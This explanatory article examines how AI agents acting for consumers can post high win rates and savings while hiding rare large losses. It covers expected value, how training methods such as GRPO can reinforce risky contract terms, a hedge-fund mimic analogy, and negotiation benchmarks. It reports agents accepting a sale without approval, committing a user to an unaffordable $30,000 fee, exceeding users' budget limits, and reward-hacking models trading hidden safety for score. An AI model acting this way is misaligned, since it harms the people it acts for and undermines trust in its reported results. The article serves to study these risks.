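# Rare large losses hidden by high win rates in AI agents that act for people

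## What an agent's average result leaves out

A delegated agent is an AI system that makes binding decisions for a person, such as buying, selling or agreeing to terms, without asking each time. People use these agents to negotiate phone bills, switch insurance policies, return goods and sell second-hand items, and mostly judge them by the average saving or the share of tasks that succeed. An agent can score well on both measures by taking risks that nearly always succeed but, once in a great many tasks, cost the user more than the agent has ever saved. Most users see a few dozen tasks at most, so most will never experience such a loss, and the risky agent will look better to them than a careful one.

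### Agents in use and the figures their users see

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one within six weeks, according to NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software that can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate, and keep working after the user closes the app. Meta says that Muse requires approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, so by default it is not strictly a delegated agent for those actions. It can become one when a user grants it standing permission. Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, gave Muse "always allow" access to his Facebook Marketplace profile and assumed that it would still need his approval before accepting offers. It agreed to a sale without him, according to the Los Angeles Times'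 *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*.

Users mostly hear about Muse in dollar amounts. NEPM's article describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, who got a $54.11 refund on some shirts after Muse spotted a later sale price. He also saves about $500 a year because Muse cancelled one subscription and negotiated another down. In Delo's *Agenti UI pretresajo poslovni svet*, a Slovenian newspaper article, a New York entrepreneur asked Muse for cheaper car insurance with the same cover. In under five minutes, Muse bought a new policy and cancelled the old one, saving $3,500 a year. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, dared users to save $1,000. In *Meta's AI chief wants Muse to make you $1,000*, Dina (2026) pointed out that many of the replies came from Meta staff and that nobody had independently checked the savings. The reporter who took up the dare for TechRadar's *I challenged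 Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* saved $35.

Pine AI, a smaller service, makes calls and negotiates bills for its customers. Its home page advertises a 93% success rate in negotiation, more than $3 million saved for consumers, an average of 270 minutes saved, and a usual cut of 20% in telecom or cable bills. An interview with its chief executive, Pulse 2.0's *Pine AI*, gives a total of more than $37 million saved and an average of $750 per user. Both totals come from the company, and they are too far apart for a customer to rely on either without knowing when and how Pine counted. The company can also earn from the savings it advertises. In one example in Pine AI's *lower your bills*, the customer saves $180 a year and Pine charges 20% of that, $36.

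Other firms use the same units. In Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025), the chief executive of CarEdge, whose agent negotiates with car dealers, claimed an average saving of over $1,000 and about five hours. In Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, Noah Shinn, who runs an agent called Instinct that hunts for forgotten subscriptions, said it simply reports back the amount it has saved. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, a user of Fo, an agent from Wajo, measured it by the $250 she recovered on returned purchases. These are all figures for gains, and none of them shows how many customers ended up worse off, or by how much.

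### Jobs, win rates and expected value

A job is one completed task with a result someone can count, such as a negotiation or a purchase. Lindsey's refund was a job with a result of $54.11. An agent's record is the observed results of its past jobs.

The win rate is the share of jobs that end in success, so its meaning depends on which jobs and outcomes the score counts. Experian, the credit-reporting company, offers a bill-negotiation service called BillFixer. It is a useful comparison whether or not AI does the negotiating, because Experian explains its percentage more fully than most. According to Consumer365's *How to Save on Bills (2026)* (2026), 81% of bills "resulted in savings", counting only bills that Experian negotiated with eligible providers and whose results it had enough information to verify. Readers can't tell from this figure whether the other 19% of those bills stayed the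 same or went up.

Expected value is the average result per job that an agent would reach over an endless run of jobs like its present ones. To work it out, multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For an agent that gains g dollars in an ordinary job and loses L dollars with probability p, the expected value per job is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

The average in a record is an estimate of this quantity. It tends to get closer as the agent does more jobs, provided the jobs stay alike, but it can be far off after only a few.

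A tail loss is a rare loss many times larger than the usual gain from a job. The loss probability, p in the formula, is the chance that a single job ends in a tail loss. A clean record is one with no tail loss. A clean record doesn't show that an agent is careful, because a reckless agent that has done few jobs will usually have one too.

### Agents A and B

Two hypothetical agents negotiate bills and refunds. Agent A saves $40 on every job. Agent B saves $60 on 999 of every 1,000 jobs and loses $30,000 on the other one.

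The savings are about the size of Lindsey's refund. The loss also has a precedent. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case of an agent that secured its user a speaking slot at Davos for a $30,000 fee he could not afford. The loss probability of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

B's expected value per job is

0.999 × $60 − 0.001 × $30,000 = $59.94 − $30.00 = $29.94

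Agent A saves an average of $40 a job, about $10 more than agent B, so a user who picks B gives up about a quarter of what A would have saved.

Suppose someone tries each agent on 50 jobs. B has a 0.999 probability of avoiding the loss on any one job. If the jobs do not affect one another, its probability of avoiding the loss on all 50 is 0.999^50, or about 0.95. So in roughly 95 trials of 100, B finishes with no loss and $3,000 saved, against $2,000 for A. In those trials B looks 50% better than A, although its average result is 25% worse once the rare loss is included.

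Trials with a tail loss also give an average far from the true $29.94 a job. With one tail loss in 50 jobs, B's total is 49 × $60 − $30,000 = −$27,060, or about −$541 a job. No 50-job trial can show an average close to the true one. If 1,000 people each ran the trial, about 951 would see only savings and about 49 would have at least one tail loss. Most of the 951 would recommend B to their friends in good faith, with figures to support the recommendation.

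It is worth asking how rare the loss would have to be for B to deserve the recommendation. Setting B's expected value equal to A's gives

(1 − p) × 60 − p × 30,000 = 40, so p = 20 / 30,060, or about 1 in 1,500

An agent like B but with a loss probability of 1 in 2,000 would save about $45 a job on average, which would make it a better choice than A. It would have a clean record after 50 jobs in 97.5% of trials, compared with 95% for B. A clean record of 50 jobs is therefore almost as likely from B, which the user should avoid, as from the agent with the lower loss probability. Telling the two apart takes a record of thousands of jobs.

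### Ignoring the size of a loss, and not having seen it yet

The win rate misleads even when the record includes the tail loss, because it counts a $30,000 loss the same as a failed phone call to get $5 off a bill. Suppose B has done 1,000 jobs and one ended in the tail loss (more than a third of records that long would contain no such loss). B's win rate is 99.9% and A's is 100%. Few people would turn down B's extra $20 a job over a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

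| Record | Win rate | Average per job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, any number of jobs | 100% | $40.00 |
| Agent B, 50 jobs, clean record | 100% | $60.00 |
| Agent B, 1,000 jobs, one tail loss | 99.9% | $29.94 |

Because win rates ignore the size of gains and losses, they also underrate agents whose failures do no harm. An agent that saves $45 in nine jobs of ten and nothing in the tenth has a win rate of 90% and an average of $40.50. It is a slightly better choice than A and a much better one than B, yet a ranking by win rate puts it last. Pine's 93% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the other 7%. The figure is good if those customers kept their old bills, but it might not be if a few of them lost a discount or a contract they could not get back.

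Some scores even count the loss as a success. The Davos agent got its user the slot he asked for, so a tally of completed tasks would include that deal. If B's tail losses came from deals like that, its win rate by that measure would always be 100%.

This problem comes from the choice of score, and using the average result in dollars, with losses included, fixes it. In the last row of the table, B is correctly ranked behind A, with an average $10 lower.

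In the middle row, the score is already in dollars and would include a loss of any size, but the loss has not happened yet. An analyst who wanted to allow for risk might look at the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter around their average. B's true standard deviation is about $950 a job, but in 50 clean jobs it comes out as zero because every job saved $60. No calculation from those 50 results alone can reveal the $30,000 loss. Detecting it requires either many more jobs or another kind of evidence, such as the terms the agent has been agreeing to.

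The usual way of counting savings widens the gap. AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer at the software company Datadog, had ChatGPT renegotiate his Verizon internet plan. In a little over an hour of live chat, it lowered the monthly price from $94.99 to $69.99 and obtained a $47.50 credit. Clubic puts the saving at $347.50 over a year, which is twelve months at $25 plus the credit, so $300 of it was still to come when the chat ended. A record kept this way counts a year of gains on the day of the deal but counts a loss only when it occurs, so the average includes forecast gains and no forecast losses. The practice isn't dishonest, and most customers want to know the yearly figure.

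### When a user may want the risk

Taking risks does not make an agent defective. People deliberately accept a small chance of a large loss, for instance when they choose car insurance with a higher deductible (the part of a claim that the driver pays) in return for a lower premium. A user might want an agent to take similar gambles, as long as the user knows about them and gets enough in return.

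B fails the second condition no matter what it discloses. In 999 of 1,000 jobs, it saves the user $20 more than A does, which averages $19.98 a job over all 1,000. In the remaining job, it leaves the user $30,040 worse off than A would have, which averages $30.04 a job. So the extra savings don't cover the cost of the added risk. B would have to save a little over $70 in an ordinary job to match A's average.

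An agent that saved $80 in an ordinary job, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a large loss, would have an expected value of $49.92 a job. If its provider told users plainly about that risk, someone with ample savings and many bills to negotiate could sensibly choose it over A.

Someone with $5,000 in the bank could just as sensibly refuse. In an expected value, a $30,000 loss is exactly 500 times as bad as a $60 loss, but the real harm is greater for a household that would have to borrow the money or couldn't borrow it. How much greater depends on the household, so the decision belongs to the person who would have to pay. That person needs to know how large the loss could be and roughly how likely it is, and can't learn either from an average saving of $60.

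## How an agent can buy a good average with rare losses

Agent B saves $20 more than agent A in an ordinary job. If B is no better at haggling, the extra savings probably come from a trade, because companies often charge less when a customer gives up a protection or accepts a risk. A customer who makes that trade takes on an exposure, which is a commitment that could lead to a tail loss. The agent's record shows the lower price straight away, but not the exposure.

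### Everyday savings that come with an exposure

| What the agent does | What the score includes | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the user to an insurance policy with thinner cover | The lower premium | Claims that only the old policy would have paid |
| Books a hidden-city air ticket | The lower fare | A cancelled return flight, or a missed event |
| Buys from a seller who offers no refunds or buyer protection | The lower price | The whole price, if the goods never arrive |
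| Threatens to walk away from something irreplaceable | The discount, when the other side gives in | What the user loses when the other side lets the deal go |
| Accepts a liability clause for a lower price | The lower price | Any damage the clause makes the user pay for |

A hidden-city ticket is a ticket for a connecting journey that the passenger plans to leave at the connecting city, because it costs less than a ticket that ends there. Airlines commonly forbid this and can cancel the rest of the booking if they notice. They can also reroute the passenger through a different city. Usually neither happens, and the record of the agent that booked the ticket shows a cheap flight.

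A user who buys from an unprotected seller can't lose more than the price, so it is easy to work out when the risk is worth taking. An agent that pays $870 for a $900 phone comes out ahead on average only if fewer than 1 in 30 such sellers fail to deliver. A liability clause is harder to judge because the contract may not cap what the user could owe.

In insurance, the saving can be small next to the loss. The New York entrepreneur who saved $3,500 a year had asked Muse for the same cover. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent without that instruction saves a driver $200 a year by lowering the limit on what the insurer pays people the driver injures from $500,000 to $100,000. A crash that causes $500,000 of injuries would then leave the driver owing $400,000. The savings make up for that loss on average only if such a crash happens less than once in 2,000 years of driving. At exactly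 that rate, a driver who kept the lower limit for 40 years would have a 98% chance of saving $8,000 with no large claim.

Unlike B's gamble, thinner cover may raise the average outcome in dollars. Insurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out to cover their own costs. An agent that always cut cover would therefore tend to save money across many customers, even after counting every uninsured claim. But people buy insurance because they could not pay a large claim themselves.

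*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental figures on threats to walk away. The researchers trained a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to buy products by haggling with another model that played the seller. They scored the buyer on how much it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. A deal at the seller's cost scored 1, while a deal at the full budget or no deal at all scored 0. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product. It opened at $10 and later bluffed that it could go no higher than $30, which the seller accepted.

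The researchers also tested the trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that was not used in its training. The buyer scored 0.408 on average, more than twice the 0.182 that GPT-5.4 scored as a buyer, but it closed only 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. Scoring a lost deal as 0 is reasonable for a product that other shops sell, but not for a house or the only flat near a child's school.

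The ranking changes if a lost deal costs the user enough. Let c be the cost of a lost deal, in multiples of the bargaining room, and assume that each buyer's score and rate of lost deals are averages over the same negotiations. The trained buyer then averages 0.408 − 0.25c and GPT-5.4 averages 0.182 − 0.086c, which are equal when c is about 1.4. If the bargaining room on a flat is $1,000 and losing the flat would cost the user more than about $1,400, GPT-5.4 is the better buyer to send, despite its lower score.

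A user would soon notice an agent that lost one deal in four. If the agent instead used a threat that failed once in a thousand negotiations, the user would get a long run of discounts before the first failure.

### Users keep the agent with the best short record

Users can come to favor risky agents just by comparing results, even if nobody designed the agents to take these risks. Suppose that after every 50 jobs, each user of A or B compares results with one user of the other agent, then takes whichever agent saved more. B wins about 95% of these comparisons, so after the first round about 95% of users have B. The share stays there in later rounds because each time about one B user in twenty suffers a tail loss and switches to A, while nearly all A users switch to B. A company that tests two versions of its agent on real customers and keeps the one with the higher average saving would make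 the same choice.

This arithmetic assumes that people follow recent results, and experiments suggest they do. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, asked people to choose 100 times between a guaranteed 0 points and a gamble. The gamble won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1. Nobody told the participants the odds, but they saw the results of both options after every choice. They chose the gamble in 71% of trials.

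Other participants faced the reverse gamble, which lost 1 point nine times in ten and otherwise won 10, for an average of +0.1. They took it in only 28% of trials, so a fondness for gambling doesn't explain the earlier result. In both cases people chose as if the rare result mattered less than it did. The reverse gamble is like paying extra for a refundable fare, which wastes a little money on most trips and saves a lot on a few. An agent that bought such protection for its users would look worse than its rivals most of the time, even when the protection was worth the price.

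The points in the experiment were worth little, since participants could win a bonus of at most £0.50. But the rare loss came up about ten times in every hundred trials, so participants had far more chances to learn from it than a user of B does.

### Training on the average result

Training can push an agent the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times. Developers score each attempt, called an episode, and adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an agent in training finds a contract clause that gets a better price but leads to a tail loss once in 10,000 jobs. If 2,000 episodes include the clause, the probability that none ends in the loss is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. In that case, every episode with the clause has a better price and no tail loss, so training makes the clause more common.

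Even the 82% figure applies only if the loss can happen during training. Liu and colleagues ended each episode when the two sides agreed on a price, one of them quit, or they ran out of turns, which suits a study of haggling. But if an agent learns to negotiate contracts in episodes that end at the signature, none of them will include the lawsuit that comes two years later. The developers would have to add the cost of the clause to the score themselves.

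Some training methods also shrink a large loss when one does occur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, and Liu and colleagues used it too. The method runs the same task several times and gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

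Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the reward is dollars saved, and in a group of eight attempts, four accept a risky clause and save $60 each while four refuse it and save $40 each. The average is $50 and the standard deviation is $10, so each risky attempt has an advantage of +1 and each careful one has an advantage of −1. The advantages of the four risky attempts add up to +4.

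If one of the risky attempts loses $30,000 instead, the group's average falls to about −$3,700 and its standard deviation rises to about $9,900. The disastrous attempt has an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven have about +0.38 each, including the three that accepted the clause without a loss. The advantages of the four risky attempts now add up to about −1.5. So a loss 500 times as large as the usual gain discourages the clause less than half as strongly as one group without a disaster encourages it. A loss of $3 million would discourage it no more, because dividing by the standard deviation would again give an advantage of −2.65. If each group had at most one disaster, disasters would have to occur in nearly three groups out of four to cancel the encouragement from the other groups.

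That result follows from the formula alone, and real training runs are more complicated. Some evidence suggests that GRPO can fail to remove harmful actions even when the failures are in the data. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) shows that GRPO should on average discourage an action that makes failure more likely, but reports that training did not effectively punish some such actions. These failures were failed tasks, which are much more common than tail losses.

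Developers may also limit the size of rewards to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues limited every reward to between −1 and +1. Under that rule, a deal that cost the user a little more than the bargaining room would get the same reward as one that cost 30 times as much.

The crudest approach rewards the agent for closing a deal. A ruinous contract then scores as well as a good one, and often better than walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns against this because a model that follows the negotiation protocol but accepts irrational deals has failed. Models already lean towards agreement before any training in negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models routinely abandoned contested positions after limited resistance, and they blame training that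 aims to make assistants agreeable. In tests by Liu and colleagues, their model before training offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations.

The developers fixed that fault by ending the episode with a reward of −1 whenever the buyer went over budget. Within the first few rounds of training, the model had almost stopped overspending, and in the final tests the rate was 0.10%. The penalty worked quickly because the fault appeared in about one negotiation in ten and the developers knew to score it. A clause that does harm once in 10,000 jobs would rarely appear in training, and the developers would not know to score it.

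### Experiments on risk-taking in trained models

Experiments have so far tested only parts of the argument that training on savings produces agents like B, and none of those described here used a loss nearly as rare as B's.

Part of the argument is that raising a score can leave unscored harm in place. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in simple grid games with two scores. The models could see the observed reward but not the hidden one, which measured whether they had behaved safely. In one game, the models took a shortcut through a hazardous area, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but only 13.39 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and in some cases got worse. The researchers'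 explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safe one.

This is good evidence that more training on the same score will not remove a harm the score doesn't measure. But the harm in these games happened often, and anyone with access to the hidden reward would have seen it after a few runs.

Horowitz and Plonsky tested two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which took a losing gamble in 74% to 90% of trials, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the gamble's past results. After losing 10 points, the models mostly avoided the gamble on the next trial and went back to it on the one after. A simple rule, choosing whichever option had just earned more points, matched 81% to 98% of their choices. An agent that adjusted its tactics this way would return to a risky clause almost as soon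 as that clause had cost someone money. Both models date from 2024, however, and newer ones may learn better from the same feedback.

Newer models handle risk more sensibly when someone tells them the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from the coin flip to the sure amount. If the coin flip pays either 20 tokens or nothing, a model that maximizes its average payoff should switch at about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, so it gave up some of the average to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral because they changed the sure amount in steps of one token.

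Several leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average payoff to avoid a gamble worth $10, and 24% when the gamble was worth $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0% to about 8%. A model with any of these levels of risk aversion would turn down B's gamble if it were given the odds, because B's average is lower than A's.

Risk-neutral choices can still be wrong for the user. Claude Opus 5 was more careful with a person's tokens than with its own, switching at 7.98 tokens when choosing for a person and at 9.10 when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol made no such distinction, so it might accept a gamble with a good average as readily for someone with $5,000 in the bank as for someone with $5 million. All the bets had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say that very unlikely extreme results need a separate study. A phone company also doesn't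 tell the agent how often a clause will cause trouble.

Developers can change a model's attitude to risk through further training, which *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found effective in several models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained models to fit a written description of a cautious character, which included an exact formula for how much they should dislike losses. Under the formula, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth a sure $38. One of B's jobs would be as bad as a certain loss of about $29,300, so an agent that followed the formula and knew the odds would refuse the job.

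The training did not always carry over to new settings. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues also trained models directly on multiple-choice gambles. When these models had to divide a budget without a list of options, they often put all of it on the gamble. Character training carried over better on the two Qwen models, but not on the two Gemma models. An agent that passes a multiple-choice test of caution may therefore act differently in a negotiation, where nobody lists the options.

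### Foster and Young's mimic

Economists have studied the same problem in hedge funds, private investment funds whose managers often keep their methods secret. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) asked whether investors could tell a skilled manager from a mimic by returns alone. A mimic is an unskilled manager or agent whose record matches a skilled one's until a tail loss.

They compare each fund with a benchmark, such as government bonds. Let x be the factor by which the fund beats the benchmark in a year, so that x = 1.10 means an excess return of 10%. A manager without skill can't get x above 1 on average. The theorem states that he can nevertheless produce any series of excess returns x1, x2, ..., xT, each at least 1, with a probability of at least

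1 / (x1 × x2 × ... × xT)

For 10% a year over ten years, that is 1 / 1.10^10, or 38.6%.

The proof shows how a fund manager can do this by selling options, contracts that pay the buyer a fixed sum if, for example, a stock index is below a chosen level on a given date. If the fund holds $100 million and he wants to gain 10%, he sells options that would pay out $110 million in total, and picks the level so that buyers will pay $10 million for them. The fund now holds $110 million, just enough to cover the payout. If the index is above the level on that date, he owes nothing and the fund has gained 10%. If it is below, he must pay out the entire fund.

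The price of the options limits how likely the fund is to be wiped out. Buyers have paid $10 million for a chance at $110 million, so at a fair price the chance is no more than 10 in 110, or 1 in 11. The fund therefore survives with a probability of at least 10/11, which equals 1/1.10. The manager can do all this in a day and keep the money in the benchmark for the rest of the year. He does the same the next year, and the survival probabilities multiply.

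On average, the manager's investors do no better than the benchmark. The fund has a 38.6% chance of growing to 2.59 times what the benchmark would have produced, and otherwise it ends up worth nothing. But in the years before a crash, his returns are identical to those of a manager who can really beat the benchmark by 10%.

Relative to expected returns, the mimic's fees are at least as high as the skilled manager's. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund that charges 2% a year plus 20% of excess returns, when safe bonds pay 5%. Over ten years, a skilled manager earns more than $80 million and a mimic can expect more than $40 million. Foster and Young add that it hardly matters to investors whether the mimic is a con artist or has fooled himself. Likewise, agent B can mislead people without intending to.

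### Deferred bonuses, equity stakes and penalties

Foster and Young then tested four common ways of making managers share the risk. One is a high-water mark, which pays a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This doesn't reduce the mimic's bonuses, because his fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses.

Deferring the bonus doesn't deter a patient mimic, because the fake returns compound at exactly the rate needed to make up for the risk of a crash. A mimic who has to wait ten years has only a 38.6% chance of being paid, but a fund that survives has grown to about $352 million by then, and the bonus has grown with it. The bonus has an expected value of $43.3 million, or about $26 million in today's money, on top of the yearly management fees.

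An equity stake requires the manager to keep some of his own money in the fund. The mimic's stake has a 38.6% chance of multiplying by 2.59 and is otherwise lost, so on average he gets his money back. The skilled manager's stake multiplies by 2.59 for certain. Both also collect fees from outside investors, and the mimic's expected fees are 38.6% of the skilled manager's. Adding the stake therefore leaves the ratio of their expected wealth at 38.6%. The mimic could also place bets elsewhere that would pay him if the fund crashed.

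A penalty might deter the mimic. Suppose the manager has to leave a deposit with a third party and loses it if the fund does badly. The mimic has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit and a 38.6% chance of earning his fee. He stays away if the fee is less than $1.59 (0.614 / 0.386) per dollar of deposit.

The skilled manager never loses his deposit, but he could have invested that money himself and made an excess return of $1.59 per dollar over the ten years. So he too stays away if the fee is less than $1.59 per dollar of deposit. This limit is the same for mimics and skilled managers for any series of returns, so a penalty large enough to keep out every mimic also keeps out the skilled managers.

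Foster and Young (2010) report in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers can still profit from gaming their fees under deferred payments, penalties, and clawbacks, which take back bonuses already paid. They contrast this with performance measures, some of which are immune to manipulation. This difference matters for scoring agents.

### How far the theorem applies to AI agents

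The mimic can match any record because the theorem assumes a market where he can sell tail risk at a fair price whenever he likes. An agent that handles household bills can only take the trades that insurers, airlines and sellers offer, and these may pay badly for the risk. B's extra savings cover only about two-thirds of its rare losses, so it gets about two-thirds of a fair price. The same savings would be a fair price if the probability of a loss were about 1 in 1,500, the break-even figure.

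A bad price makes the mimic worse for the user but only slightly easier to catch. With a fair price, B would have a clean record after 50 jobs in 97% of trials instead of 95%.

In one respect, an agent can hide the risk better than a hedge fund can. A fund can lose only what is in it, so at fair odds a 10% gain carries about a 1 in 11 chance of ruin. An agent that can sign contracts can commit its user to far more than the job is worth, and a larger loss can be rarer for the same gain. The mimic's fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving ten yearly reports. An agent that gained $20 a job at fair odds, against a possible loss of $30,000, would have the same chance of a clean record after about 1,400 jobs.

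The mimic also needs investors who can't see what he is doing. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers have to prove themselves by being open about their strategies and risks. Openness should be easier for delegated agents, because they leave behind policies, tickets and contracts that someone can inspect before a loss happens. A user who looks only at the savings misses this chance to find the risk early.

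A vendor, the company that provides the agent, may be paid much like a fund manager, taking a share of savings and bearing none of the losses. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* (Chondrogiannis et al., 2022) shows that one-sided bonuses create a conflict of interest between fund managers and their investors when prices can jump. Foster and Young note that a mimic who dislikes risk can protect himself by running several funds with independent gambles. A vendor with thousands of users already has this protection, so it collects a steady income even though each user faces a small chance of ruin.

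### The deposit that would deter B's vendor

The result on penalties applies least well to agents. It depends on a skilled manager's ability to invest the deposit at his own high rate of return, but an agent's skill at haggling over phone bills doesn't raise the return on money in escrow. The vendor of a careful agent gives up only what it could have earned by using the money elsewhere in the business, so a deposit might keep out B without keeping out A.

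Suppose that each vendor takes 25% of savings, a little more than Pine's 20%. For every user, it places a deposit of D dollars with a third party. The user receives the deposit after a tail loss, and the vendor has to replace it to keep the customer. A's vendor earns $10 a job. B's vendor earns $15 in an ordinary job and loses the deposit once in 1,000 jobs, for an average of

0.999 × $15 − 0.001 × D = $14.985 − 0.001 × D

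B's average falls to zero at D = $14,985. Above that, a company that could offer only B would lose money on it. A company that could build either agent would prefer A once D rose above $4,985, because B's average would then be less than $10 a job.

Both figures depend on knowing that the loss probability is 1 in 1,000, and usually nobody knows it. A deposit of $7,500 works without that knowledge. It is 25% of the $30,000 loss, so the vendor bears the same share of losses as it takes of savings, and its income is always a quarter of the agent's expected value. At a loss probability of 1 in 1,000, the vendor would earn about $7.49 a job with B and more with A. If the probability were 1 in 2,000, B would be better for users and more profitable for the vendor.

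Tying up money has a cost, which brings back a weaker form of Foster and Young's objection. If that cost is 5% a year after any interest on the deposit, a $7,500 deposit costs the vendor $375 a year for each user. For a user with 50 jobs a year, A's vendor collects $500 in fees and keeps $125 after paying that cost. B's vendor collects about $749, expects to lose $375 in deposits and pays another $375 to fund them, so it roughly breaks even.

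A's vendor collects $200 from a user with only 20 jobs a year, so it can't afford a deposit above $4,000. That is less than the $4,985 needed to make B the less profitable agent. Under these assumptions, a deposit separates the two agents only for people who give their agent at least 25 jobs a year.

The deposit also has to cover each user separately. With 10,000 users and 50 jobs each, B would cause about 500 tail losses a year. If a single deposit covered all of them, the first loss would use it up and the other 499 would cost the vendor nothing. The money has to stay in place for as long as the user is exposed to a loss, which for a liability clause could be years after the job.

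The deposits won't at first deter a vendor that believes its agent is careful. But with 500 losses a year, it would be making a $7,500 payout more than once a day, and it would have good reason to find out why long before most of its users noticed a problem.

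## What tests and incidents show about current agents

A vendor that pays out 500 deposits a year knows how often its agent fails, but everyone else has to rely on published tests and news reports. In the tests, researchers know how much each side can afford, so they can count how many deals closed and how many of those were bad.

### High deal rates and unequal results

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a test called TERMS-Bench to put 13 language models through the same 1,800 price negotiations. Each model played the buyer in half of the negotiations and the seller in the other half, with a limit on how much it could pay or how little it could accept. Its opponent was a program with its own hidden limit and fixed rules for making and accepting offers. GPT-5.2 worded the program's decisions but did not influence them. Since every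 model faced the same opponents, differences in the results come from the models.

In 1,200 of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. The distance between the two limits is the bargaining room. In the other 600, the buyer's limit was below the seller's. The program never went past its own limit, so any deal would have cost the model's user money, and the right response was to walk away.

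Four of the measures matter most to someone choosing an agent:

- The deal rate is the share of the 1,200 possible deals that the model closed.
- Surplus efficiency is the average share of the bargaining room that the model won for its user, counting a missed deal as zero.
- The false agreement rate is the share of the 600 impossible negotiations that ended in a deal.
- The critical violation rate is the share of all 1,800 negotiations in which the model broke a basic rule, for example by going past its user's limit or naming a price outside the permitted range.

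| Model | Deal rate | Share of bargaining room won | Critical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.8% | 64.0% | 0.06% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 0% |
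| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 2.06% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 0.61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |

Doubao had the highest deal rate but ranked twelfth by how much it won for its users, while GLM-5.1 ranked twelfth by deal rate and second by how much it won. With $1,000 of bargaining room, GLM-5.1's share would be worth $686 to its user and Doubao's $522.

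A high deal rate doesn't require a language model. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It closed 99.9% of the possible deals, the same as Doubao, and won 38.7% of the bargaining room.

The models' false agreement rates barely differ. Twelve models never made a deal in the 600 impossible negotiations, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one (0.17%). This is encouraging, but the test made such deals hard to reach. Because the program held to its own limit, a model could make a deal only by going past its user's limit by the whole gap between the two sides.

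Some models offered more than the user could pay but did not reach a deal. Zhang and colleagues found that GLM-5.1 committed critical violations in 24 of its 1,800 negotiations, yet had no false agreements. Offering too much is already a risk. These offers did no harm only because the seller wanted even more, and they would not appear in a count of deals.

The models that broke rules did not win more as a result. Claude Opus 4.6 won the largest share with no critical violations. The four models with the most violations won between 60.1% and 68.6%, similar to the models with none. In this test, at least, a good average did not indicate that a model was breaking its user's rules.

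Zhang and colleagues also got similar results when they repeated the test on 11 of the models with more realistic prices, based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products. The ranking by surplus changed little (the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the same order), and no model agreed to an impossible deal.

TERMS-Bench can't reveal rare large losses because the two sides negotiate only a price, within a published range. The worst possible result is a bad price, since an agent can't give up a protection or accept a liability clause in return for a discount.

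### Losses behind an ordinary profit margin

In an extension of the test, the models bought stock for a merchant who had to resell it and cover costs. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best of the simple rules. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the deals and lost money on 32.6% of those it closed.

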